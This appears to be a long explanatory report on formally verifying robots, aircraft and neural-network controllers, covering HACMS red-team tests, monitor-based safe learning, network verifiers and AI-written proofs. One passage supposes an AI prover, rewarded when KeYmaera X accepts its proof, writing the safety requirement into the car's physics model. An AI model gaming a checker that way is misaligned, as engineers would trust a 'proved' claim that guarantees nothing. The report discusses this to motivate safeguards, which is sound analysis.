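The researchers also simulated obstacles designed to cause a collision, and disturbances larger than the model allows. The sandbox correctly reported that the physics no longer matched the model. According to the paper's text, the fallback then kept the simulated robot safe, but a figure caption mentions a collision caused by the environment, so the outcome is unclear. In either case, VeriPhy guarantees nothing after such a report. The sandbox returns control to the user's code, which can try to limit the damage.

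These experiments show that a proved sandbox can run on cheap hardware without constantly stopping the robot, which had been a concern. They are weaker evidence of safety, because the robot is slow enough that its stopping can reasonably be modeled as instantaneous, which is not true of a car. The robot's sensor also detects only about 94% of obstacles under typical indoor conditions, and the controller, the monitor and the fallback cannot detect an obstacle that the sensor misses.

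### Bugs at the edges of verified software

The best evidence about which assumptions fail in practice comes from studies of verified software that doesn't control a physical system. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that let several computers work together reliably. All three had machine-checked proofs. The researchers read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users.

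Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. The researchers found none in the protocols that the proofs covered. So the proofs seem to have worked, but a user's server can still crash because of bugs outside what they covered.

Because the bugs are concentrated, testers know where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests mainly the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. In VeriPhy, the corresponding place to test would be the six driver functions.

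A study of compilers found a similar pattern. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how John Regehr used randomly generated programs to find 325 bugs in C compilers, including the verified compiler CompCert. CompCert's bugs were in a part that its developers had not yet verified and in its model of the hardware. Six years of computing time spent on testing found no wrong-code errors in its verified middle part, while every other compiler tested had bugs in that part.

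Both studies probably understate the problem for cyber-physical systems. A network connection has a published standard that a tester can compare the code with, but no comparable document describes how a particular car's brakes behave on a particular wet road.

### Attacks on verified aircraft

HACMS was a programme of the US military research agency DARPA to build vehicles whose software could resist hackers. Its tests were unusually demanding because professional attackers (the Red Team) had the source code and all the documentation, and were given six weeks to break in.

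The programme began with ordinary vehicles, and the Red Team found serious weaknesses in all of them. The team could connect to a small quadcopter in flight, stop it responding to its operator, crash the operator's computer and take over the controls.

Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software over three 18-month phases. By the end of the first phase, it had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. The researchers proved that the software was free of a large class of memory errors, that it would discard any message without valid credentials, and that every valid message it received would eventually reach the motor controller. The Red Team again had six weeks to break in, but it failed.

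For the second phase, the researchers added a camera application that ran on unverified Linux, because few real systems consist only of verified code. The seL4 kernel kept this application separate from the flight-critical software. The Red Team started with full administrator rights on the Linux side. It could destroy the camera application, even in flight, but it could not break out of the Linux partition or disturb the flight. The team had no more success with a version of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots.

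In the third phase, the researchers added a proved monitor that stops the helicopter from leaving a defined area, whatever the rest of its software does. In a demonstration, neither malware from a corrupt maintenance worker nor a camera that arrived with malware could make the helicopter leave the area.

Fisher and colleagues report that the Red Team was not allowed physical access to the vehicles during the tests, and that the programme assumed the hardware was correct. The proofs also do not cover radio jamming, which can stop messages from arriving. They concern software security, so they would not reveal a wrong assumption about how the helicopter flies in a strong wind.

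The programme had no comparison vehicle with the same redesign but no proofs. The researchers had also moved most of the code to a safer programming language and made the quadcopter check who was sending it commands, and these changes alone would have stopped many attacks. The second phase is better evidence for the value of proof, because the attackers were already inside the system and only the separation that seL4 enforces kept them from the flight controls. But they had only six weeks, and a hostile government could spend years and begin by attacking the hardware.

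## What changes when the controller is learned?

The monitor on the HACMS helicopter kept it inside a defined area whatever the rest of its software did, and would have done so even if that software had been a neural network. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers (its weights) that training sets. No programmer writes a guard into it, and reading the weights doesn't reveal whether it has learned one. Researchers have tried two ways of getting a safety proof anyway. One is to leave the network unproved and let it choose only among actions already proved safe. The other is to prove that the network itself always chooses a safe action.

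### Letting the network choose among proved actions

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to prefer the actions that earn more. A car that learned to drive this way would crash often during training and might still crash afterwards. But a dL proof usually shows that several actions are safe, without determining which is best. The program can learn that safely if it takes only those actions and the proof's model is correct.

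In 2018, Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, turned this idea into an algorithm that uses two ModelPlex monitors. At each step, the learner must choose an action that the controller monitor allows, unless the model monitor has just raised an alarm, in which case it may choose any action at all. (Some guaranteed-safe AI proposals include a similar filter, known as a gatekeeper.)

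The theorem assumes that the model correctly describes what happens after every allowed action. If this assumption holds, every state the learner reaches is safe from the first step of training. This is true for any learning algorithm, because the proof does not depend on how the learner chooses among the allowed actions.

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated car that follows another car. After training, they started the car from each of 12,848 states in which a crash was avoidable:

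| Learner | Training steps | Crashes | Loses the leader | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| Ordinary | 100,000 | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Restricted | 1,000 | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| Restricted | 100,000 | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |

The restricted learner never crashed, as the theorem guarantees, but it fell behind the leading car from 96% of the starting states. According to the paper's text, it fell behind less often than the ordinary learner, but the table shows that it did so more than five times as often. The ordinary learner is also a weak comparison, since it hardly improved with a hundred times more training. The experiment supports the safety theorem but gives little reason to think the restriction helps a car learn to drive well.

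In a second experiment, the simulator sometimes pushed the cars 2 units closer together, which the model doesn't account for. With a 5% chance of a push, the restricted learner crashed from three to seven starting states. With a 50% chance, it crashed from 41, or from 34 if it was also rewarded for returning to behaviour consistent with the model.

A network trained under this restriction doesn't necessarily learn to be safe. In *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020) penalised a learner whenever it proposed an action that the monitor rejected. The learner performed worse and still didn't learn to avoid unsafe states. An operator who switches off the monitor after training therefore has no reason to expect safe behaviour.

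### When the model may be wrong

If the learner may take any action once the model fails, the system loses its safety guarantee. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, instead start with several candidate models, each with its own safety proof. The learner may take only actions that every remaining candidate allows, and the algorithm discards a candidate when an observation contradicts it. They prove that the system stays safe if one of the candidates is accurate.

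Suppose the braking car has one model for dry roads (*b* = 5 m/s²) and one for wet roads (*b* = 4 m/s²). At 20 m/s, it may at first accelerate only if it is at least 53.0 m from the obstacle, the minimum distance under the wet model. If it then brakes for one control cycle and its speed falls to 19.5 m/s, rather than the 19.6 m/s the wet model predicts, the algorithm discards that model and the minimum distance at 20 m/s falls to 42.8 m. One version of the algorithm favours actions whose results help distinguish the candidate models.

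The candidates can come from automatic edits that change a model and its proof script together. One edit makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle and adds the matching steps to the script. In a cruise-control simulation where an unknown factor scaled the car's acceleration, the new method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 for the 2018 method. The researchers translated the monitors into Python by hand, a step that VeriPhy's proved chain of tools is designed to avoid.

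The guarantee holds only while the list of candidates includes an accurate model. On ice, the car's braking would contradict both models and leave the list empty. In the algorithm as printed, an empty list rules out no actions, so the car could accelerate towards the obstacle. The same could happen if it started to rain after the algorithm had discarded the wet model.

### Proving the network itself

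A monitor needs a safe fallback, which some machines don't have. An aircraft, for instance, can't stop in mid-air. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, therefore check the network before anyone uses it. They take the invariant and the controller monitor from a finished dL proof and combine them into one condition on the network. For the braking car, it would be:

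```
v² ≤ 2b(m − x) ∧ v ≥ 0  →  a = −b  ∨  (a = A ∧ guard)
```

Here *a* is the acceleration that the network chooses for position *x* and speed *v*. At 20 m/s, the network must brake whenever the car is between 40 m and 42.8 m from the obstacle. Farther away, it may brake or not. Its choice at less than 40 m doesn't matter, because a car that satisfies the invariant is never that close at that speed.

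The condition contains no loop or differential equation, so a network verifier can check it. Such a tool tries to prove that a network's outputs satisfy a condition for every input in a given region. Teuber and colleagues proved that if a sound verifier finds no violation, the original safety claim holds with the network as the controller, for any length of time. The claim carries over because the network refines the proved controller, meaning it does only what that controller was already allowed to do.

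Most verifiers accept only linear conditions, but this condition contains *v*². The researchers' tool encloses each curve between straight segments and passes the resulting linear problems to an existing verifier. A violation in the gap between the curve and the segments may not be real, so the tool checks it exactly. This is feasible because the networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In a region where no unit switches between the two, the whole network is a linear formula of its inputs, so the exact check needs only those inputs as variables.

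The main test used networks of 270 ReLU units each that imitate an aircraft collision avoidance system. The researchers took the safe regions from the proof by Jeannin and colleagues, so they didn't have to model the aircraft again. They considered only encounters in which the other aircraft flies level, and ignored the output that means no conflict. Of the eight networks, one for each previous piece of advice, only the two used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe. Proving each of them safe took about 20 minutes.

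The other six were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples each. In one case, the network first advises the pilot to climb and then to descend, which leads to a near collision six seconds later. For aircraft that don't fly level, the researchers found counterexamples even for the two networks that had passed.

They also trained a network to steer a simulated airship in gusty wind. The network performed very well on average, but the verifier showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space because it could not handle certain unlikely gusts. Tests with random wind had not revealed this.

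### A highway car and a drug dose

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies the method to a car on a single highway lane. The other car may accelerate and brake freely within its limits, and the controlled car's braking power and reaction time may also vary. The paper uses one dL proof to derive conditions for monitoring a neural network, restricting its choices and verifying it.

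Before they could verify anything, they found that the simulator didn't match its written specification. Its "brake" action lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, so a car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 would speed up to 15 when the network output "brake". They trained a new network with a direct brake, and the verifier found it unsafe too. Starting from the verifier's counterexamples, the car crashed 538 times in the simulator's default traffic and 3,593 times when the car in front braked. Because the verifier selected these starting states, the counts don't measure how often the car would crash in ordinary driving. A second network, meant as an improvement, was also unsafe.

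Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, proved that a network which chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin never takes a modelled patient above a toxic concentration, however many doses it gives. The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. They proved in Rocq that the patient stays below the limit if, at each dose, the current concentration plus the peak that the new dose would cause by itself doesn't exceed it. This condition is linear in the dose, as network verifiers require, but the verifier Marabou couldn't check it as stated. They therefore replaced the exponentials in the formula for the peak with upper and lower bounds, split the condition into two slightly stronger ones that Marabou could check, and proved in Rocq that these two are sufficient.

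Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, so the trusted base includes Marabou and the software that connects the two. The researchers also didn't evaluate how well the network treats infections, and a network that gave almost no antibiotic would satisfy the same theorem.

### From pixels to positions

The condition for the braking car takes the position *x* and the obstacle's position *m* as given. A self-driving car has to estimate its distance from the obstacle using a camera image, and a wrong estimate can cause a crash even if the network satisfies the condition. Fulton and colleagues make this point with nearly the same braking-car model, in which *m* is the position of a stop sign. They also list two assumptions that can fail on real roads: that the designer knows which actions every vehicle and person might take, and that the equations of motion are accurate enough.

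Their partial solution searches the image for small template pictures of the objects that matter for safety. A monitor then checks the positions of these objects, while the learned network still receives the whole image. In the video game *Road Runner*, the monitor needs the positions of the car and the coyote, but not of the bird seed, which the network learns to collect for points. However, the template search is not guaranteed to find the coyote.

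If the vision system's error had a proved limit, the rest of the safety proof would be fairly easy. If the error were at most 1 m, the car in the braking example, travelling at 20 m/s, could accelerate when the measured distance was at least 43.8 m. Stating the limit formally is hard because someone would have to define every image that a camera might take of a stop sign, including signs in fog or behind a branch.

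One substitute is a second network that generates the images. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems in which a generator turns a distance and four other numbers into a picture of a car at that distance, and another network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs and checks that the estimate is close to the original distance. A successful proof covers every picture the generator can produce from the chosen inputs, but a real camera can take other pictures. The generator is therefore part of the model, and someone has to check it against real pictures.

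### Letting training find the invariant

People can also use training to search for the invariant, which they had to supply themselves in most of the earlier proofs. One way to express an invariant is a barrier function, which assigns a number to each state. The number must be at least zero in every starting state and negative in every unsafe one, and no allowed step or motion may take it from at least zero to negative. The braking car's reserve, 2*b*(*m* − *x*) − *v*², is a barrier function that a person found. A Lyapunov function plays a similar role in proofs that a system settles to an equilibrium.

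In a learned certificate, the barrier or Lyapunov function is itself usually a small neural network. Training adjusts it until the conditions hold in a sample of states, and a checker then searches all the states for a violation. Any violation it finds can be added to the training data. The check doesn't depend on how training found the function, much as a prover's kernel checks a proof regardless of which tactic produced it. But in practice the checker is often a general network verifier or arithmetic solver, so that tool becomes part of the trusted base.

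Checking the certificate is the bottleneck, because its conditions must hold throughout the state space. Dividing each of six state variables into 100 intervals would produce a trillion boxes. Verifiers use more efficient methods, but the difficulty still grows quickly with the number of variables. Teuber and colleagues reported in 2024 that, for continuous motion, researchers had verified such certificates only for linear, single-layer controllers.

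The 2026 competition included certificate problems with two to six state variables and about 1,000 to 4,000 weights. Another problem concerns a 275-weight Lyapunov function for a drone that moves in two dimensions. To make verification easier, the problem's designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them. A proof would therefore apply to this network, and someone would still have to bound how far it differs from the equations.

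### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

All these proofs treat the weights as raw numbers. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tested whether proofs about a network get shorter with the help of mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to explain how a network computes its output. The networks were transformers, the type behind today's language models, but very small, with a single layer. Their task was to find the largest of *K* numbers, and the proofs had to show that a network is right at least a certain fraction of the time.

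The simplest proof is to run the network on every input. This gives the exact accuracy, but when each input is a sequence of *K* = 4 numbers with 64 possible values each, there are about 17 million inputs, and each number added to the sequence multiplies this by 64. A shorter proof uses an explanation of the network to cover many inputs at once. Wherever the explanation is only approximately right, the proof has to assume the worst case, so the guaranteed accuracy may be well below the true accuracy.

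Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding leads to shorter proofs. They also found that a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound, so the bound can be used to test the explanation. The main obstacle was small deviations from the explanation that follow no pattern. Checking them one by one would make the proof too long, so a short proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all make the answer worse, and their effects add up. A larger network would have many more of these deviations. The researchers suggest accepting estimates for the typical case instead, but those would not prove that the bound holds.

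A bound on accuracy is also weaker than the safety claims about cars and aircraft, because a network that is provably right on 99% of inputs could still fail on the inputs that matter most.

### How large a network can a verifier handle?

The answer depends mostly on what the claim covers:

| Claim | Network | Inputs covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes don't change an image's label | 138 million weights | A small region around each chosen image | Competition problem |
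| A learned certificate is valid | 275 to about 4,000 weights | A region of states or the whole bounded state space | Competition problem |
| Aircraft advice never leads to a near collision | 270 ReLU units | All modelled encounters with level flight | Proved for 2 of 8 networks |
| Doses never exceed a toxic level | 192 hidden units | All modelled patients and concentrations | Proved |

Those sizes show only what the tools attempted, because research teams proposed the competition problems and the overall scores don't show which ones the tools solved. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 claims and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

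The claims about the largest networks are usually the narrowest. In one set of problems, a camera moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre. A guarantee that covers such a small movement wouldn't help a robot that drives across a room. But the claims are becoming richer. In 2026 the competition introduced a format that can express nonlinear conditions and claims about several networks at once.

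Verifiers make mistakes. The organisers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 58 from nnenum. Teuber and colleagues used an earlier version of nnenum for their aircraft proofs. The second-place tool, which its developers built mostly with Claude in two months, had none. Ladner and colleagues want to require verifiers to produce proofs that other programs can check, but describe this as a longer-term goal.

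None of these results comes close to supporting a safety claim about a whole language model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends that engineers instead verify components around the model, choosing those whose correct behavior they can specify precisely.

### What retraining does to the proof

Developers retrain networks much more often than railways change their brakes. If a monitor restricts the network to actions proved safe, the proof still holds after retraining because it doesn't depend on the network's weights. The new network may propose unsafe actions more often, and the monitor would then intervene more, making the machine less useful. But if developers retrain the vision system, any measured limit on its error is out of date, and the monitor may be using wrong positions.

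When the proof is about the network itself, only part of it has to be redone after retraining. The dL proof and the condition derived from it remain valid, as does the Rocq proof about vancomycin, which holds for any network that meets its condition. The new network has to be verified from scratch, and verification took between 17 minutes and five and a half hours of computer time for the aircraft networks. This takes little human work unless the new network fails. If it does, the verifier's list of unsafe regions can guide further training, although the next attempt may also fail, as the highway car shows.

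A learned certificate is more fragile because it depends on how the controller and the machine behave together. Retraining the controller can make the certificate false, and training then has to find a new one, perhaps starting from the old. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the compact-proof method as a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation of how the network works, and returns a guaranteed lower bound on its accuracy. If the explanation still fits after retraining, someone can run the program on the new weights. Otherwise, the bound may become too low to be useful, and a researcher has to work out how the new network operates.

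Developers can also verify a controller during training. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) runs verification in every training iteration to steer the controller towards behaviour that a verifier can confirm. This makes a successful proof more likely, but each new version still needs a final check.

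## Do AI-written proofs remove the burden?

The seL4 proof is about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years. In August 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote a machine-checked proof 65 times as long in eleven days. Proving now takes far less work, at least in mathematics and ordinary software. The other four parts of the proof burden have shrunk less, because software can check a proof but can't check whether a model or a specification is the right one.

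### Proofs that people no longer write

Claude's proof was a Lean version of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ if *n* is greater than 2. Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s in a 129-page paper that took months to check, according to SiliconANGLE. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and no other Lean or mathematics. A team of Claude agents broke the argument into 29,511 theorems and proved them in parallel, building on Lean's library and two earlier human projects. Before work on a theorem began, other agents usually checked that it was true as stated, which exposed several false ones early.

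On the fifth morning, the agents' shared plan allowed one to three more weeks to finish one major step, a theorem by Barry Mazur. They finished it that evening. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads one of the human projects, told Anthropic that the proof assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. Two independent checkers also accepted the proof. An older version of one of them, nanoda, had accepted the bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July.

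In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert reports that an earlier version of Claude could complete many complex steps alone but needed a human "project manager" to guide it through the whole formalization.

Line counts used to be a fair measure of the labour behind a proof, but they no longer are when an AI writes it. The seL4 team produced about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year. Anthropic counts about 13 million lines of Lean in the Fermat proof, or about 10.5 million without generated boilerplate. At seL4's rate, even the smaller number of lines would have taken about 1,050 person-years.

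Fermat's Last Theorem is hard to prove but otherwise ideal for an AI prover. Mathematicians agree on what the statement means, so it needs little specification. It also isn't about a machine, so nobody has to model a physical system or update the proof when that system changes.

### From crash tests to theorems

Software is a harder test because a theorem about a program needs a specification and a model of the computer that runs it. In October 2026 Anthropic and the start-up Theorem found a way to get specifications for many programs at once. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

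The specifications came from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and record any crash. The libraries already had such tests because they take part in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests continuously. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that the researchers automatically converted the tests into formal specifications. Each theorem thus covers every input up to 64 MB, rather than the sample a test would try.

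EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for each of those entry points, that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check written into the code by a programmer). This guarantee is useful because attackers often exploit memory errors, but it is modest. A decompression library that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy it, much as a car that never moves satisfies the braking car's safety claim.

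The property works for 123 libraries because it doesn't depend on what any of them is for. Cars and robots have no equivalent property. Even for "the robot doesn't crash", Mitsch and colleagues had to choose between four versions for ground robots, and the right choice depends on who else is near the robot.

OpenNET reports that for one program, the Linux kernel's version of the widely used compression library zlib, Claude also proved that the code conforms to the published standard for its data format. This theorem covers what the program is supposed to do, but it was possible only because other people had already written the standard.

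The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, which would take 18,000 person-years at seL4's rate. OpenNET gives about 600,000 lines for a binary (a compiled program) of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines of proof per instruction. The seL4 proof has about 23 lines per line of C, but the two ratios aren't directly comparable because one line of C usually compiles to several instructions. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the same project at a billion lines, more than five times OpenNET's figure, which is another reason not to draw much from such totals.

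OpenNET reports that the attempt to prove the libraries safe also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and that Claude prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Finding such bugs is valuable even if the proof doesn't establish what it was meant to. Keles argues the same about testing in general, because a person can read a bug report and confirm it, while a claim that a system has no bugs of some kind depends on every definition behind it.

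### A proof about a different computer

Claude's proofs are about a modelled RISC-V processor, a fairly simple design, running Linux. The programs use musl, a small version of the C standard library. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM", the processor types in ordinary computers and phones, and with the much larger glibc. The theorems don't cover the programs or processors those people use, although the bugs Claude found may well affect them too.

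The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 are trying to close this gap. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) shows how much harder the real target is. Before a C program starts its own work, glibc on x86 tends to run about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V. One function called during this startup, which compares two pieces of text, has 14 instructions in musl, with 4 jumps. The version that glibc selected for Zellic's processor has 316, with 45 jumps.

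The project began in mid-September 2026, and by the end of October the team had a Lean proof that covers every run of one small program. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the processor is the same as the one in the team's development machine, that the operating system never refuses a request for memory, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. The theorem also allows the program to crash during start-up, as long as it does nothing forbidden before crashing.

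Building a model of x86 and a useful set of proof tools in six weeks is impressive. But the assumptions are like the assumption that the braking car's sensor is perfect, and somebody has to decide whether they hold on a customer's computer.

One good model of a processor can be used in many proofs, because millions of computers contain the same processor. This is a great advantage over modelling a car. Proofs about binaries allow even more reuse, because they don't need a separate model for each programming language. They also don't rely on the compiler, which matters because Regehr found hundreds of compiler bugs.

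### What people still have to read

The amount that people must read and approve is a better measure of the remaining work than the length of the proof. For Fermat's Last Theorem, people had to read and approve one line, plus the definitions in Lean's library.

For the messaging app Signal, it was much more. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents proved security properties of Signal's unmodified code, compiled for ARM processors. One property is that an attacker who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages. The proof has about 6.5 million lines and rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. That is 250 lines of proof for every trusted line, but the trusted part is still three times as long as seL4's C code. At 100 lines an hour, a careful reader would need 260 hours, or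 more than six working weeks, to read it. A proof about another program for the same processor could reuse the processor model.

DeepMind's agents wrote the proofs autonomously, but people guided the agent that wrote the specifications. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by a team at the company Succinct, goes further by recommending that people write the trusted base by hand and use AI only for the proofs. The team had no complaint about Claude's honesty. When a mistake in the trusted base made a theorem weaker than intended, Claude still proved the stronger version, which was harder. The team found most of the mistakes in the trusted base only after building its own tool for reading it.

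Reading the specification carefully doesn't protect against faults elsewhere in the trusted base. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a fuzz test of a verified version of zlib. The test exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. As in the distributed systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined, the bug was outside what the proof covered.

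Keles thinks AI-written proofs have also removed an informal safeguard. When a proof took years, readers could assume that the property wasn't trivial, because the researchers' reputations depended on the work. An AI can prove a trivial property in an afternoon, and the announcement will still include the words "formally verified". The safeguard was never perfect, since famous verified systems had bugs too, but those systems went through years of review and use that most new proofs won't get. Keles suggests replacing the phrase "formally verified" with a list of which properties have been proved and what the proof assumes to be correct.

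### When the specification is wrong

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make proofs so easy to produce that the challenge would move to defining the specification correctly. He also thought it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker, but the Lean bug of July 2026 showed that this was too optimistic. His prediction about specifications has held up better.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects examples of what goes wrong. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company, so they have an interest in concluding that writing specifications requires experts. In one example, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that uses an algorithm called Raft to keep copies of its data on several computers. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little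 to do with Etcd. When leading AI models wrote such formal models, the results scored almost 100% for syntax but only about 46% for matching the actual code.

In another of their examples, a small choice makes a theorem worthless. Researchers gave an AI translator the deliberately wrong step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ. The translator wrote the step in Lean with *x* as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is impossible and the false conclusion becomes provable.

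The same thing could easily happen to the braking car. Suppose an AI system may edit the model of the car and earns a reward whenever KeYmaera X accepts its proof. It could then write the safety requirement *x* ≤ *m* into the physics, the mistake that Quesel and colleagues warn against. KeYmaera X would still report "proved", so an engineer would notice the mistake only by reading that line.

A company can prevent this by not letting the prover change the model or the claim. DeepMind did so for Signal, where the kernel had to check each proof against the specification people had approved. This stops the AI from weakening a good specification, but it doesn't help if the approved one was wrong.

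### The CLEVER benchmark

People write wrong specifications too, probably more often than they think. CLEVER is a set of 161 small programming tasks for testing AI systems that write verified code in Lean. For each task, the system must write a formal specification from an English description and prove it equivalent to a human-written reference. It must then write the program and prove that the program meets the reference. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed one of the 161 tasks.

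In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) repeated the test with three newer AI agents, which completed up to 59. Errors in the benchmark largely explained the remaining failures. The agents reported that many of the references were wrong, and the researchers eventually listed 80 as faulty, half of the total. The CLEVER team reviewed every entry and agreed.

The table shows how many of the 161 tasks each agent specified successfully in at least one run:

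| AI model behind the agent | Valid specification | Proved equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 159 | 67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 150 | 60 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 140 | 46 |

"Valid" here means that the agent judged its own specification to be a fair reading of the English, although the researchers inspected Claude's work for obvious mistakes. The first column is therefore weaker evidence than the second. On tasks with sound references and definitions, the agents did very well at the later stages, and the best completed up to 96% of these tasks from start to finish.

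Not every mismatch came from an error. For the instruction "return the largest number in the list", one specification might leave open what happens with an empty list, and another might require an error message. Both are reasonable, but they aren't equivalent, so a test for equivalence rejects one of them. Better instructions raised the number of valid specifications Claude wrote from 147 to 157, but the number equivalent to the reference fell from 59 to 56. The researchers then asked Claude to list all the reasonable readings of each remaining task. Only 15 of the 290 candidates matched the reference.

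An equivalence test can also accept nonsense. If two specifications both demand something impossible, no program satisfies either, so they are logically equivalent.

These were short tasks with a description and examples, written by people who knew Lean, and half of the references still had errors. A specification for a train or a robot is longer and requires its writers to think about physics too, so I expect more mistakes there.

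### Can AI check the specification as well?

The CLEVER audit is also good evidence for the opposing view, that AI can take over specifying as well as proving. AI agents found most of the errors in those 80 references, and the people who wrote them had missed them. An earlier automatic test had flagged only 18 tasks. The agents on the Fermat project also caught false statements before anyone wasted time on them. Ammann (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, wants AI to speed up mathematical modelling as well as verification.

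Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which AI judges overlooked a quarter of the faulty specifications that other AI systems had written. If three reviewers each missed a quarter independently, only one faulty specification in 64 would get past all of them. But reviewers with similar training probably misread the same ambiguous sentence in the same way, so more would get through. The study tested particular models, and newer ones may do better.

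Proof can close some of the gap between model and code. Engineers at Category Labs proved a property of a model of their blockchain software, and later proved that the actual C++ function was equivalent to the model. When such a proof would take too much work, Tolmach and Klaus recommend running the model and the program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. An AI system can do both the proof and the testing.

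Neither method can show whether the specification matches what people want. An AI can ask good questions about that, such as whether a robot should leave an approaching person room to stop, and can work out how much each answer would slow the robot. Someone responsible for the robot still has to answer. So the bottleneck has moved to specification, but people's work there is shrinking too, from writing specifications towards reviewing them and making decisions.

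### Trains, aircraft and robots

None of the AI-written proofs described above is about a hybrid system. In the 2026 prover competition, KeYmaera X was run with human-written scripts, with hints and with its own automation, so the results don't show what a language model could add. For moving machines, the large drop in proof effort is still mostly an extrapolation from software and pure mathematics.

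For invariants, the extrapolation seems reasonable, because a wrong guess does no harm. Suppose an AI system proposes that the braking car is safe as long as *m* − *x* ≥ *εv*, meaning that the car can't reach the obstacle within one control cycle. At 20 m/s, this allows a distance of 2 m. While the car brakes, the left side shrinks by 20 m per second and the right side by only *εb* = 0.5 m per second, so the condition fails immediately. KeYmaera X would reject the proposal, and the system could try again. For polynomial equations, dL can in principle prove or disprove every such guess. The 40 nonlinear models that KeYmaera X left unproved in 2026 would make a good first test.

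AI could probably also do much of the routine work, such as hiding the assumptions that the solver doesn't need. But the solver would still be slow on problems with many variables.

Maintaining proofs should become easier for the same reason as writing them. If a proof script stops working after an update, an AI system can look for a new one, and the kernel will check the result. Proofs about binaries will need this often, since a new compiler version can change the machine instructions even when the source code stays the same. A railway would also have to make sure it can still repair its proofs decades later, when the AI system may no longer be available.

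Checking the model against the world has changed least. Engineers can compare a processor model with a real processor on millions of inputs at their desks, but comparing a model of brakes with real brakes means driving a car. An AI system can choose the most informative tests and analyse the measurements, so fewer tests may be enough. A thousand braking tests at five minutes each would still take 83 hours on the track, plus any time spent waiting for the rain that many of them need.

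## What would guaranteed-safe AI have to prove?

The proof for the braking car covers one car, one obstacle and one kind of accident. Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI aim for similar proofs about AI systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA, diagnose patients or manage data centres. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named and defined this family of proposals in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They object to testing mainly because it can miss serious failures. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

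### The definition

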